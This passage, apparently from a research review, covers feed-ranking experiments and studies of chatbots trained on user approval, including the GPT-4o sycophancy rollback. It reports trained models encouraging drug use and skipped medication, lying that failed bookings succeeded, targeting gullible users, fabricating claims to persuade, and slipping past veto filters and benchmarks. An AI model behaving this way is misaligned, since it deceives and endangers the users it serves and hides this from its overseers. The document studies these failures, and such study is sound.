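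The tweets the algorithm picked were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. The political tweets it picked also expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations). Readers said these political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). They reported these reactions seconds after reading single tweets, so the effects could fade or add up.

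Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter had found in internal tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so for political tweets, the feed that increased engagement was not the one users preferred.

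One remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets that each person rated highest from a combined set of about twenty. The simulated feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds didn't differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side. The set of about twenty tweets may have been too small to include civil posts from opponents that readers would have welcomed.

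### Changing how much hostility people see

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) tested whether hostile posts affect readers' feelings beyond the moment of reading. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

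The study had 1,256 participants and took place in the summer of 2024. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers equate these shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they were scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment.

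Both intervals come close to zero. Feelings changed by about the same amount in both groups, which is a little puzzling because the first group saw 91.2% fewer hostile posts and the second saw only 23.1% more. The added posts may have been more effective because they all matched the reader's own politics, or the true effects may differ by more than the estimates suggest.

Taken with the Twitter audit, this experiment suggests that engagement ranking picks hostile posts, which then make people colder towards their opponents. But the evidence for the whole sequence is weaker than the evidence for each step. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. They also found that their changes to the feed didn't significantly affect time spent, likes or reposts, although The Decoder reports a slight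 drop in time and likes among participants shown fewer hostile posts. When Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual algorithm for seven weeks, affective polarization didn't change.

### Why the results differ

The results may differ because of what people had seen before the experiments. The length of the experiments doesn't explain the difference, since the shortest, with one week of altered feeds, changed people's feelings, while three months on Facebook and Instagram changed no attitudes that the researchers could detect. Meta's participants were used to a ranked feed, so the trial could only test removing it, and removing it on X also had no effect. Gauthier and colleagues say that researchers still need to test what happens on other platforms when the algorithm is switched on.

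Some evidence also comes from people who left a platform and so lost the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In Allcott and Gentzkow's *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), people who deactivated Facebook before the election knew less general news and may have believed less online misinformation. These results fit the idea that an algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow, but leaving a platform also removes friends, groups and advertisements.

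The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political posts made up 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds and 5.3% of their Instagram feeds, but about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues captured on X. The definitions of a political post aren't identical, but the gap is large. An algorithm has fewer opportunities to change anyone's view of a topic like Ukraine when few of the posts it ranks are political.

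Results also depend on what a study asks about. In the experiment on X, opinions about current events shifted but party loyalty didn't. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the study's authors works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

All of these trials could also miss effects that reach both groups. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm changes what people write, because users learn which posts get attention. Suppose politicians write angrier posts to do well in the ranking, and this raises every reader's hostility by 3 points. People with chronological feeds read the same politicians, so hostility rises equally in both groups and the measured difference is zero. Detecting this effect would require comparing whole communities with and without the algorithm. A null result from a trial on individuals therefore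 means that a person's feed setting made little difference to that person. The algorithm could still have changed the platform as a whole.

### Comparison with chatbots

The asymmetry on X matters for the design of chatbot trials. If researchers take a chatbot away from people who have used it for a year, and their opinions stay the same, the chatbot may still have influenced them earlier. Giving a chatbot to people who haven't used one is a better test of whether it changes beliefs, though such people are becoming harder to find and may be unusual. Chatbots have no list of followed accounts, so any lasting effect would have to persist in another way, such as through a changed opinion, a habit of asking certain questions, or information the chatbot has stored about its user.

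The Twitter audit also gives reason to doubt that user feedback is a safe replacement for engagement signals, because people's explicit ratings of tweets favoured their own side. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings could learn a similar preference for agreeing with the user, although rating a stranger's tweet differs from rating an answer to one's own question.

The effect sizes from feed experiments don't carry over to chatbots. A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, so its influence depends heavily on who is posting, while a chatbot writes the reply itself and can fit it to one person's message. Feed experiments can also use a chronological feed as a comparison, and chatbots have no equivalent. But chatbots may be easier to study in one respect, because most conversations are private and other writers don't compete for space in them. A trial on individuals should therefore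 miss less of the total effect than it does on a social network.

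## Language models trained on the approval of simulated users

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings might learn to take their side, much as people who rated tweets favoured their own side. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what such training does to a language model. They ran the experiments in 2024 on small models of the time, using other language models to simulate the users.

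Companies have good reasons to train on user feedback. It costs nothing to collect, tracks the satisfaction they want to increase, and can help a chatbot adapt to each person. Users normally rate one reply at a time instead of choosing between two, so Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that works with individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### The simulated users and the training loop

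The researchers built four environments, each a large set of simulated conversations of one kind.

| Environment | The user's situation | What earned high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | Support for doing it |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error |
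| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication | Persuading the user to do it, because users who did so enjoyed it and rated later replies highly |
| Political-questions | Asks about a political topic in words that hint at an opinion | Agreement with the user's ideology |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations. The model being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. A second copy of Llama usually played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. If that copy gave a 60% probability to a rating of 8 and 40% to a 6, the reply scored 7.2.

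The rater's instructions specified what the user wanted. For political questions, they included the user's ideology and a preference for replies that matched it. For a therapy user who overspends, they included a wish for the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiment therefore assumes that agreement wins approval, and tests how training on that approval affects the model's behavior.

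Each round of training had five steps:

1. The current model replied to a fresh batch of openings, typically 160 per environment.
2. The simulated users rated the replies. In two-turn conversations, the score was the average of both ratings.
3. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.
4. KTO adjusted the model to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.
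5. The new model went back to step 1, until the ratings stopped rising.

The labels are relative, which probably explains how a safety-trained model went from giving responsible advice to giving harmful advice within a few rounds. At first, all its replies to a gambler might be cautious, but the least cautious would get the highest ratings. After the update, the model would produce more replies like those, and the ones that most encouraged gambling would get the highest ratings in the next round.

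### What the models learned

In therapy-talk, the trained model encouraged violence, theft and drug use. It told a chef who had once overdosed that a small amount of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. In booking-assistance, it often claimed that a failed booking had succeeded. At other times it ignored the failure and asked for more details, or suggested that the user might not want to make the booking. This deception was easier for the model to discover because its instructions stated that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless it told them.

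The action-advice simulation gave the model the clearest incentive to change a user's mind. After the chatbot's first reply, another model estimated how likely the user was to take the risk, and the simulation used that estimate to decide whether they did. After training, the chatbot left out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. It told one organ-transplant patient that missing a single dose of an anti-rejection drug wouldn't make a huge difference. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead so reliably to good experiences and better ratings.

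### Agreement on political questions

The political environment had four kinds of user: liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right. The chatbot's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant, so it had to work out the user's politics from the question. One user worried that schools were neglecting handwriting and mental arithmetic in favour of screens, and asked whether the chatbot agreed that the basics should come first.

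GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the replies on a scale from neutral to uncritical support for the user's politics. Agreement was already high before training and rose further. When one user asked whether violence is sometimes necessary to change society, the trained model agreed enthusiastically and praised Stalin for crushing dissent. Williams and colleagues say that only one of the four kinds of user drew particularly problematic replies, so the extreme ones were probably concentrated in that group. With the others, the model may more typically have taken the user's side on schools or taxes, which is less shocking but closer to everyday use. A model that does this can give a liberal and a conservative opposite answers without storing information about either.

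The training rewarded the model for matching users' opinions and gave it no incentive to change them. Each conversation contained a single reply, and the rater's instructions fixed the user's ideology, so nothing the model wrote could alter it. If a real user became more confident after such a reply, that would be a side effect. Training over longer interactions could create an incentive to strengthen people's views if committed partisans rated agreement more highly than moderates did. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns in exploratory runs, but training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training on one or two turns.

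It is unclear whether the high level of agreement at the start came from pre-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early study found sycophancy in models that had only been through pre-training, but a later test of OpenAI's models at that stage didn't reproduce the finding. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the model's high-scoring replies. For example, if 30% of a model's replies to political questions flatter the user but 60% of its best-rated replies do, training will produce more flattery. The simulated political users' ratings almost certainly met this condition, because those users were instructed to prefer agreement. A company could check whether its real users' ratings meet it by collecting ratings on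 a sample of replies before any training.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Because some people who tell a chatbot about an addiction don't want encouragement to continue, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. "Gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful plans, and the rest rewarded it for trying to talk them out of such plans. The chatbot received notes on each user, presented as its memory of them, that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

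Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant worker named Mateo, who had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife, and both versions sent the same message. The model praised the independent Mateo for facing up to his anger and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his wife should be more submissive and his staff more fearful.

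One model can do this because its policy gives a reply for each situation, and the notes are part of the situation. A constructed example shows why training favours such a policy. Suppose an encouraging reply gets a 9 from gameable users and a 2 from everyone else, while a cautious reply gets a 3 and an 8. With 2% gameable users, the average ratings are:

$$\text{always encourage: } 0.02 \times 9 + 0.98 \times 2 = 2.14$$

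$$\text{always caution: } 0.02 \times 3 + 0.98 \times 8 = 7.90$$

$$\text{fit the reply to the user: } 0.02 \times 9 + 0.98 \times 8 = 8.02$$

The last policy has the highest average rating, but only by 0.12 points, so a company tracking that average would barely notice the change. Training can still produce this policy if it includes enough conversations with gameable users. The number of these conversations probably matters more than their share of the total. A service with 10 million rated conversations would have 200,000 from a group of this size.

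The model also has to recognise gameable users. With these made-up ratings, encouragement raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any cue that makes a user slightly more likely to be gameable is enough. If only 2% are, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A note that calls the user gullible could easily meet that standard, but a subtle turn of phrase might not.

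Half the users in the follow-up experiments were gameable, which limits what those experiments can show. In one, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use this cue even faster than it had learned to use gullibility, so it needs only a cue that predicts ratings, not a concept of vulnerability. When the difference lay in subtle wording, the model struggled to tell users apart after one message but could do so after a second. When the openings were identical and only the user's later reply could reveal the difference, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with the others. Williams and colleagues wrote in their 2024 preprint that a model trained this way "will" learn to target a 2% minority, but changed "will" to "can" in the peer-reviewed version.

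The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes gave the user's dependence on it as a reason to validate them. This is some evidence that the system planned its influence, although nobody had asked it to. But the researchers repeatedly instructed it to find the root of its motivation, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the answer.

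### Two attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety data, made up of replies that people had judged harmless or harmful, into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. This may be because a model can learn to behave well on the safety examples without carrying that behaviour over to a different situation, such as a conversation with a gambler who wants encouragement.

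They then had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model being trained could learn from them. They tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. No version was clearly best. The vetoes often reduced harm, but they failed in two ways.

In the booking-assistance and action-advice tasks, the veto model missed subtle manipulation. It caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. The original model mentioned a technical problem, and the model trained without vetoes invented dates and a price. The model trained with vetoes agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer. A user could easily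 mistake this for considerate advice, and it would make them less keen on the festival for a reason unrelated to it.

For therapy and political questions, the veto model removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies. It apparently generalised from borderline cases, in which a slightly more indulgent reply got a slightly better rating. A filter that removes only the worst examples therefore leaves ratings that still push the chatbot towards harmful replies.

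### What standard tests missed

The researchers also gave the trained models three public tests, on which higher scores are worse. The first measures how far a user's stated guess shifts the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how far the model's comments on a poem, argument or solution change when users say they like it or wrote it. The third measures how often at least one of the model's 25 continuations of a sentence is toxic.

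| Training | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

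The model that singled out 2% of its users scored no worse than the original, because the test questions didn't include notes describing the user as gullible. The model with added safety data scored much better than the original, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these scores would think the safety data had worked. The tests did detect part of the change from political training, which raised the sycophancy score from 0.14 to 0.23. A better test would use conversations like those in the training data, including any information the system has about each user.

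### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to be appealing but stay faithful to the source. Unlike a default assistant, the models were explicitly asked to persuade in the sales and election tasks, so the unintended result here is the false content they produced.

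GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, some of them from fiction, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character chose between two messages. One method taught the model being trained to imitate the message the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the characters would say about the messages.

The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat the original in 55% of contests. The misstatement rate is the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged. It flagged sales pitches for possible misrepresentation and messages in the other two tasks for numbers that did not appear in the source.

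| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misstatements before (%) | Misstatements after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 3.04 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.87 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 7.51 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.43 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

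Misstatements rose in five of the six rows. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't list a material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article's figure was at least 78. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is, because it pairs the sales and election gains with increases in misstatement from a different model or training method.

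Some of the changes are also small. Qwen's misrepresentation rate in sales rose by 40%, but only from about 9 pitches to 13 out of 1,024. When El and Zou replaced the characters with short demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still increased. Invented numbers in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and in social media posts they rose clearly for only one of the four combinations of model and training method. The evidence that competition produces misstatement is therefore fairly good for sales pitches and weaker for campaign statements and social media posts.

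El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on people. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), participants said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. This is close to the gain in the simulation, so success with simulated customers seems to carry over to real ones. The significance test assumes the 925 choices are independent, but they came from 38 people judging 49 products, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 implies. El and Zou also didn't ask participants whether they believed the false claims or were persuaded by them.

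In both studies the reward was approval or choice. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded models for raising a simulated juror's belief that a defendant was guilty. With a sceptical juror, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

### From simulated users to real ones

The main objection to Williams and colleagues' experiment is that they wrote the harmful preferences into the simulated users. They reply that only a small minority of real users would need to have such preferences. People may plausibly reward validation, rate a reply before its consequences appear, or fail to see that a chatbot hasn't done what it claims. But for the result to carry over to a real chatbot, enough of the minority's ratings must also reach the training data, the chatbot must recognise these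 users, and the company's other training signals must not outweigh their ratings.

Neither study measured what people believed. The closest evidence that Williams and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human approval made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. Those evaluators did come to hold false beliefs, though about whether an answer was correct and not about politics or their own lives.

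The problem has appeared in several models. Williams and colleagues got similar results with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and El and Zou used newer models. But all these models are far smaller than today's leading chatbots. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, while better safety training or a more capable veto model could make it less effective.

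Real users could also be harder to exploit than simulated ones. El and Zou point out that people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which a simulated customer can't do with only two sales pitches to read. This protection should be weaker when a user asks for a political opinion or for reassurance, because there is often no fact to check. Repeating the therapy experiment on real people would mean letting a chatbot get worse over several rounds while vulnerable users rated it. The closest substitute is evidence from chatbots that companies have already tuned on user signals, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Chai's chatbots.

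## Chai and GPT-4o, two deployed chatbots tuned on user signals

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to keep them talking longer and bring them back more often. The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, a small language model. Chai used this version because training on novels had made its replies less bland than training on ordinary dialogue did.

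### Choosing the replies that keep people talking

Chai inferred which replies users found engaging mostly from what they did next. One rule labeled a reply engaging if the user sent at least one or two more messages, and another labeled it unengaging if the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. A reward model then learned to predict these labels from the recent conversation.

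When a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-N selection. Chai didn't retrain the chatbot on the scores, but selection alone can greatly change what users see. Suppose that one in five of a chatbot's replies flatters the user and that the reward model always scores flattering replies highest. The chance that at least one of four candidates is flattering is $1 - 0.8^4$, so 59% of the replies users see would be flattering.

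Chai tested three reward models for 30 days on separate groups of new users. It measured retention, the share of users who were active on day 30, in groups of at least 10,000. The table shows the improvement over the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
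| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10 in 100 people would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best reward model would have raised that to about 13. In a shorter test, a larger reward model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation increased conversation length by 51%. The retention result is better documented than the conversation-length result. The paper's abstract claims gains of up to 70%, more than any figure in its tables, and the text has placeholders such as "X%" where some results should be.

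The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. This may be because people who don't ask for another reply are usually content with the one they got, while a conversation may continue because a reply was confusing. Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to content, since adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

The experiment by Irvine and colleagues shows that a company can use behavioural signals to choose replies that increase use. It doesn't show whether those replies agreed with users more often, and it didn't measure whether they changed what users believed.

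### Training on reactions at Meta

Meta has gone further by training chatbots on such signals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI assistant. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

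The experiment used three versions of a Llama 3 model, trained with rewards that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version then answered at least a million messages from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
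| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The two models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also tried to end conversations, because people often give a heart to a friendly last message. The more strongly trained one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished, and both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Chai's continuation signal instead rewarded keeping the conversation going. We therefore can't predict which habits a chatbot will acquire just from knowing that a company trains it on user signals.

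The most worrying finding for users' beliefs is that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Only the other rewards can protect accuracy, and they lose influence as the weight on hearts grows. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where there is often no fact to check. Han and colleagues didn't test whether the models agreed with users more. Their significance tests treat every message as independent, although one person can send many, so the evidence for the 9.7% gain is weaker than its p-value of 0.034 suggests.

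*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, but the team found behavioural data too noisy to be the main reward. They relied mostly on trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue within ten minutes served only to help select training examples.

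Each new version then went through a week-long test on live users. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both the number of days on which people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and the amount of use among those who used them, by up to 19.4%. The twelfth version failed its test, with the amount of use falling by 2.9%. Its win rate over its predecessor, as scored by the reward model, was 70.7% on conversations from real users but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. It had learned to score well on the reward model without pleasing people. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

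The live test caught this failure because the failure reduced engagement, so the test would miss a model that increased engagement by agreeing with people. The main measures of reply quality that Nie and colleagues list include length, emojis, positive tone and unnecessary refusals, but none tracks agreement with the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of this kind to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which the company had intended.

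OpenAI trains its models on a mix of rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. These included fresher data, better use of memory (information kept from a user's earlier conversations) and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The standard tests before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Citing four employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add in the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that these users were also more likely to come back each day. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going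 and to validate the user. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable test results and user data, and it decided to launch the update.

Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the restored version.

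OpenAI is much more certain about what happened than about why. The table separates what happened from why, using OpenAI's May post and a shorter one from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI states it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | As fact |
| OpenAI launched it because trial users responded well | As fact |
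| The update relied too much on short-term feedback, which made replies overly supportive | As fact, in the earlier post |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check | As a belief |
| User feedback amplified the shift towards agreement | As likely |
| Memory and fresher data contributed too | As possible, in an "early assessment" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

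Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that OpenAI's teams found the cause was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their account may reflect what the company learned after its posts, or it may simplify the posts. Neither post compares two models that differ only in the thumbs-up reward, as Han and colleagues did with hearts, so the public evidence can't separate the effect of that reward from those of the other changes.

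It is also unclear how new the reward was. The earlier post describes training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the later one lists it among the changes in this update. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for years. Both OpenAI posts could be right if earlier training used the ratings differently, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

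Whatever the exact cause, user approval was both part of the reward used to train the update and the main evidence for releasing it. Testing whether users like a model is a weak check on one trained to be liked, because any flattery that raised the reward would tend to improve the test results too.

The episode shows that a company can release a markedly sycophantic model without meaning to. As with Chai, no one has measured how the model affected users' beliefs. The complaints came from people who noticed the flattery, who may not be the people whose views it changed.

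### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some models to volunteers first and publish known limitations with each update.

OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't promise to stop training on user feedback. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction could help if people enjoy flattery at first and regret it later. But optimizing for the longer term can also create an incentive to change the user, as the recommender simulations showed. For example, someone who has come to rely on a chatbot's approval might report being satisfied for months.

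OpenAI still faced commercial pressure after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The model validated users less and resisted delusional ideas more, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

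Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Altman also wanted to make "better use of user signals". Futurism takes this to mean increasing engagement even if the models become more sycophantic. The phrase is too vague to support that reading, because a company can use such signals to find faults or compare versions without using them to reward the model. But it does suggest that OpenAI was not moving away from user signals after the GPT-4o episode. None of these accounts shows how much weight user feedback has in training OpenAI's current models.

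### How the weight on feedback changes the replies

A standard formula shows how adding one reward can weaken another. It assumes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, here a number $\beta$ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities differ from the original ones. If training finds the best possible solution, the new probability of a reply $y$ is

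$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty, so the reward has more effect. Real training only approximates this solution.

In a constructed example, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the chatbot can give a candid reply or an agreeable one. The agreeable reply starts with a probability of 20%, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The candid reply scores 1 on the main reward and 0.2 on user feedback, while the agreeable reply scores 0 and 1. The company takes a weighted average of the main reward and user feedback.

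| Weight on feedback | Reward for candid reply | Reward for agreeable reply | Agreeable replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3% |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 23% |

For the middle row, the agreeable reply gets $0.2 \times e^{0.30/0.5} = 0.36$ and the candid one gets $0.8 \times e^{0.76/0.5} = 3.66$. The agreeable reply's share is 0.36 divided by 4.02, or 9%.

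With 30% of the weight on feedback, the candid reply still has the higher reward. Training makes the model less agreeable than it was at the start, but agreeable replies are almost three times as common as they would be without the feedback. OpenAI suspects this happened with GPT-4o, where a reward that had been limiting sycophancy lost some of its influence. A company that compared the new model only with the untrained one would see an improvement, even though users would find it worse than the previous release.

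Training raises agreement above the original 20% only when the weight on feedback exceeds about 56%, the point at which the two replies have equal reward. Stronger optimisation increases the advantage of the reply with the higher reward. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 gives 0.3% agreeable replies at a 30% weight and 36% at a 60% weight.

### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Real chatbots can agree or disagree in countless ways, and some agreeable replies score better than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* extends the formula to this case. It considers messages in which the user holds a false belief, and sorts the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. Let $p$ be the original share of endorsing replies. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the endorsing replies, and $M_0$ the average over the rest. (The paper itself writes $e^{\beta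 r}$, so its $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.) Training then changes the share of endorsing replies by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(M_1 - M_0)}{Z}$$

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when $M_1$ is larger than $M_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the original model almost always corrects the error, so moderate training has little effect. The effect is larger when the model is about equally likely to give either of two answers.

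When the penalty is strong, the condition reduces to whether endorsing replies have the higher average reward. When it is weak, a few replies with exceptional scores can decide the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of endorsing replies score 0 and the other 10%, the unusually charming ones, score 3. Endorsing replies then average only 0.3. If they start at 20% of all replies, training with a penalty strength $\beta$ of 2 reduces them to 17%, but training with a $\beta$ of 0.5 increases them to 58%. A company could therefore find that corrections score higher on average and still make its chatbot more sycophantic by training with a weak penalty.

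The paper traces the reward gap to the people who compare replies. The gap depends on whether they prefer a reply that endorses the error or one that corrects it, and on how strong each preference is. In the usual reward model, each pair contributes the logarithm of the odds that raters pick the endorsing reply. If they pick it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative. The reward model would then slightly favour correction, although raters leaned towards the endorsing reply in most pairs.

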